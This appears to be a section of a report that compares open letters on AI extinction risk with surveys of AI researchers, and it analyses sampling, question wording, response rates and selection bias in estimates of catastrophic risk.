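### Could anyone do this for AI?

A comparison like Anderegg's needs a list of people who signed the opposite statement. The nearest equivalent in AI is a letter that BCS, the British professional body for computing, started circulating on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement was published. It opens with the claim that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". More than 1,370 people had signed by the time BCS announced it, about twice the 689 on the fullest known copy of the extinction statement.

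But the two letters drew their signers from different groups. BCS described its signers as "technologists and thinkers" from universities, health, industry and professional bodies. They included Austin Tate, an emeritus professor of AI at Edinburgh, but also an entrepreneur and the head of the think tank Demos. The BBC's headline, *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, described them all as experts. BCS published only a selection of names from signers who had agreed to be listed, so outsiders can't count the AI researchers or check whether anyone signed both letters.

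Even within one field, the side with fewer people could have the longer list of signers. In a field of 10,000 people, 60% might think extinction is a serious risk. If 3% of that group sign a warning and 9% of the other 40% sign a reply, the warning gets 180 names and the reply gets 360.

The signers were also endorsing different claims. The BCS letter goes on to say that AI will be a force for good if people get the important decisions right, and that Britain can help to lead on professional standards and regulation. BCS's sign-up page, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, told people that by adding their names they agreed that the UK could help to lead on international standards. That explanation did not mention extinction, although the letter appeared below it. Someone who cared mostly about professional standards could have signed without giving much thought to the letter's first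 sentence, much as Bruce Schneier overlooked the word "extinction" in the other statement.

The table shows which texts a person could reasonably have signed with each of four views.

| View | Pause letter | Extinction statement | BCS letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a serious risk, and a pause would help | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extinction is a serious risk, but a pause would backfire | No | Yes | No |
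| Extinction is very unlikely, but companies are moving too fast | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Extinction is very unlikely, and good standards are enough | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Hinton held something like the second view in 2023. He and BCS opposed a pause for nearly the same reason, that some countries would ignore it and gain an advantage, but they disagreed about extinction. A simple division into "worried" and "not worried" would miss their agreement about a pause.

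The letter showed that about 1,370 people were willing to sign it, but Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said it showed that "the tech community doesn’t believe it ends with the nightmare scenario". The Center for AI Safety made a similar mistake when it wrote about establishing a consensus with a few hundred names. The two claims contradict each other, but both lists could easily come from a single field in which most people had signed neither.

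Anderegg and colleagues could rank signers by expertise by counting their publications about climate. Ranking the signers of the AI statements would be harder, because the result might depend on which papers were counted. A count of machine learning papers would favour people who build the systems, whether or not they had ever studied the risk of extinction, while a count of AI safety papers would favour people who chose that subject because they were already worried.

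AI also lacks a group like the IPCC contributors, whose work implies a position. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. But the report describes disagreement among experts about the most extreme risks, so contributing to it doesn't imply a position on those risks.

A better design would start with a fixed population, such as everyone who published at a major machine-learning conference in 2022, before any of these statements existed. Researchers could check each person against the warning lists and the rival lists, then report how many signed one kind, the other, both or neither. This would at least make the two sides' counts comparable. Those who signed neither would almost certainly be by far the largest group, and researchers would have to survey them to learn their views.

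## What do surveys of AI researchers show about the same questions?

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about catastrophic risk. In one survey from December 2024, about half of the respondents gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad, so the worry behind the extinction statement is common in the field. But the respondents split almost evenly on whether AI progress should speed up or slow down, which the lists of signers don't show.

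The people who run a survey first choose a population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year. They invite people regardless of their opinions, so a researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary gets the same invitation as one who fears it, and both answers count. They also know how many people they invited, so they can report how many didn't reply.

### The AI Impacts series

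AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It kept the questions nearly identical between rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are easier to compare.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those who received an invitation. AI Impacts gave participants one of three versions of a question about extinction. The main version asked what probability they put on future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome, but only if it happened because humans could not control advanced AI systems. The third added a 100-year limit to the main version.

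| Version of the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances (main version) | Mean 15.7%, median 5% (149 answers) | Mean 16.2%, median 5% (1,321 answers) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | Mean 20.5%, median 10% (162 answers) | Mean 19.4%, median 10% (661 answers) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | Mean 14.4%, median 5% (655 answers) |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks, but the high means show that this minority is too large to ignore.

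AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five major conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

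On the main version of the question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. All three versions together received 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech site SMARTmania reported matching figures in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Researchers' concern about extinction probably increased over the year, but not by much. The median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can make that jump when only a few of them change their minds. The mean for all three versions of the question together rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. That difference of 1.6 points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points from random variation in who answered. The response rate also fell between the two rounds. These answers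 were already about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

### How much the wording matters

The second version of the question covers only extinction that results from humans losing control of AI. That is just one way the outcome in the main version could happen, so the second version should get a lower probability, but it got a higher one in both years. The gap in 2023 was 3.2 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

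Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control gave people a specific scenario to imagine, which is easier to believe than an unexplained catastrophe. The 100-year limit lowered the mean slightly, as expected, since it excludes later catastrophes.

The questions about timing show a much larger effect. In the 2024 round, the typical respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. AI Impacts also asked when all occupations could be automated, and the corresponding date was 2098. Portfolio reported that the researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand the 56-year gap.

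The answer format also affects survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered as odds. The effect may be much smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers. But 1% feels like a very small answer in a percentage format, even though it is 10,000 times too high for someone who thinks the chance is one in a million.

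People who quote the surveys often change the wording again. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI's dangers, gives the 14.4% from the 2023 survey as the mean "extinction risk". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but have no say over their future. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to separate the two, so the answers don't show how likely they thought extinction was by itself.

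### The nine in ten who didn't reply

About 760 respondents to the 2024 survey gave a probability of at least 10%, more than twice as many people as the 310 AI scientists who signed the extinction statement. They make up about 4% of the addresses that AI Impacts wrote to. The true share on the mailing list could be anywhere from 4%, if nobody who failed to answer agreed with them, to 96%, if everyone who failed to answer did. Without assumptions about those people, a survey with a 10% response rate proves little more than a list of signers does.

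The survey is far more informative in practice because about 730 people gave lower probabilities, and a list of signers has no place for them. Call people who gave at least 10% "worried", and let *p* be their share of the respondents. If worried researchers were *r* times as likely to reply as the others, their true share of the population is

(*p* / *r*) / (*p* / *r* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 51%, the true share is 68% if worried researchers were half as likely as others to reply, 34% if they were twice as likely, and 17% if they were five times as likely. A fivefold difference would be extreme for a survey about AI progress in general.

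Self-selection can strongly skew polls of people who attend an event because they are interested in its subject. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. The median answer before the event was around 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience weren't all AI researchers, the wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, so self-selection explains only part of the gap.

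AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, according to the abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That is reassuring about the characteristics AI Impacts could look up for people who hadn't replied, but those didn't include their opinions on extinction.

Critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected AI Impacts with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Researchers who sympathise with that movement might be more willing to answer AI Impacts' surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, since someone who expects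 AI to become very powerful may be both excited and frightened by that prospect. AI Impacts defended its methods in an *FAQ* published in October 2025, and conceded that it may have explained them too briefly in 2022.

A better-established bias is that AI Impacts probably reaches too few researchers at frontier companies, the people who could sign Pacing the Frontier. It finds people through their publications, and these companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Interviews only partly fill the gap. According to SMARTmania, the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them by the time of its report. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly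 high. The median answer to a somewhat broader question in AI Impacts' latest survey was also 10%. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

### Researchers are not trained forecasters

Even a survey that every AI researcher answered would show only what they believe, and they could be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

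Forecasters with good records on other questions give much lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts exchanged arguments with "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting political and economic events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as about 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

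The superforecasters deserve some credit for their track records, but those records come mostly from questions that resolved within a year or two, often about events with many precedents. Nobody knows how well their forecasting skill carries over to a technology that doesn't exist yet. The difference between the two groups shows that a person's profession can affect their answer even after months of argument with the other side.

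Experts also disagree a great deal with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, attributes half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to the uncertainty that individual experts expressed. For example, the median expert thought it 60% likely that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put it at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

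The institute asks the same panel about near-term events and scores the answers once the results are known. The scores can show which experts forecast AI well in general, but not whether they are right about catastrophe. In spring 2026 it also asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr.

### Other surveys, other propositions

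Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and more than three-quarters agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". That claim is similar to the extinction statement but easier to accept, because someone could think researchers should be concerned without wanting governments to treat the problem like nuclear war.

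Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Only about a fifth of the experts he surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the general idea behind Stuart Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot. He took this to mean that not knowing the arguments makes people less worried. The cause could also run the other way, because people who find the subject implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes his experts as forming two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell have had much the same argument in public.

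Portfolio also mentioned a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. It didn't name the study, but the description fits the 2025 survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. O'Donovan's team asked an open question, so respondents had to come up with their own answers.

The 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' results because the questions were different. In 2024 AI Impacts listed scenarios for the next 30 years and asked how much concern each deserved. Forty-six percent of respondents thought that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, but a person can rate several dangers as serious and have only one main concern. More respondents were worried about false information such as deepfakes (83%) and the manipulation of public opinion (77%). The early signers of the pause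 letter who gave interviews in 2023 had similar worries.

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology consulted a different group using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and revise their answers, here over three rounds. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, IDM reported. These probabilities are not comparable with estimates of extinction, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, for example, cost more than $100 billion.

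The results also depend on which experts are chosen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 272 experts, of whom 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine gave a frontier AI company as their employer. People who have studied these risks should know more about them, but many probably entered the field because they were already worried. Like a list of signers, the panel can't represent AI researchers in general.

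Newspapers and websites have also run smaller polls:

- Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said that too little is known to give an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.
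- Cybernews, a technology site, asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 how plausible it was that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible.

The Swedish poll had only 103 respondents, so its margin of error would be nearly ten points even if they were chosen at random. That is too large for the percentages to mean much, but it is interesting that some people declined to give an estimate. About 94% of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 analysis gave a number for extinction. Some of them may also have thought that nobody knows enough to answer, and entered 5% or 10% because the form had a field for a number.

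### Would the respondents have signed the extinction statement?

None of these surveys is known to have asked researchers whether they agreed with the extinction statement. AI Impacts' question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and it is about how likely these outcomes are, while the statement is about how important it is to prevent extinction.

The probabilities in the surveys can't confirm or refute the signatures, because a researcher's estimate doesn't determine whether he signs. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still sign, while someone who puts it at 20% might refuse because he thinks governments would only make things worse or that a treaty would be unenforceable. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years is not far from the typical respondent's answer, although it covers a narrower outcome and a shorter period.

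The surveys can still give a rough idea of how many researchers might agree with the statement, if the reader chooses how likely a risk must be to count as a global priority. If a 10% chance is enough, about half of the 2024 respondents should agree, and if it takes 25%, about a quarter should. Many people would accept a much lower threshold for the end of humanity, which would produce a clear majority, but some of that majority may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment when they answered.

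The closest thing to a direct test of the extinction statement is a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, conducted before the statement was published. In it, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Like the statement, the survey question made a comparison with nuclear war, and respondents could simply agree or disagree. The result suggests that a large minority of the field took the danger seriously before ChatGPT came out, and that most did not. Repeating the survey with the extinction statement and a question about probability would cost little, and would show how low an estimate people can have and still agree.

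AI Impacts also asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted it to have more or much more priority. This question is probably the closest match to what the extinction statement's signers asked for, but safety research can include making today's systems more reliable, which someone who doesn't fear extinction would also support.

### More division about what to do

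Both the surveys and the lists show that serious concern about AI is not confined to outsiders or a handful of famous scientists. They match much less closely on how fast AI should develop. In 2024, AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Only 9% chose much slower progress, up from 5% a year earlier. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems.

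The pause letter's demand for a halt to training the largest models would presumably appeal most to the 9%. But AI Impacts asked about the pace over five years, and someone could want a six-month pause to write some rules, followed by rapid progress. The answers also predate the AI incidents and public warnings of summer 2026. Still, they make it hard to believe that the pause letter represented the views of most AI researchers, even if most of them shared some of its worries.

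In 2025, Field asked a question closer to the superintelligence statement: "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Signers of the superintelligence statement would mostly choose one of the first two. But a person could want to delay superintelligence and still want AGI, which only has to match people, not surpass them.

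The statement in Pacing the Frontier is about automated AI research, where interviews provide better evidence than large surveys. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about how soon it would happen and what governments should do, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

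Company researchers may be less sceptical because they see the newest systems first, or because people who believe in explosive growth are more likely to join those companies. An outside organisation could find out how common their view is by surveying every researcher at the frontier companies, including those who didn't sign Pacing the Frontier. It would need the companies' staff lists.
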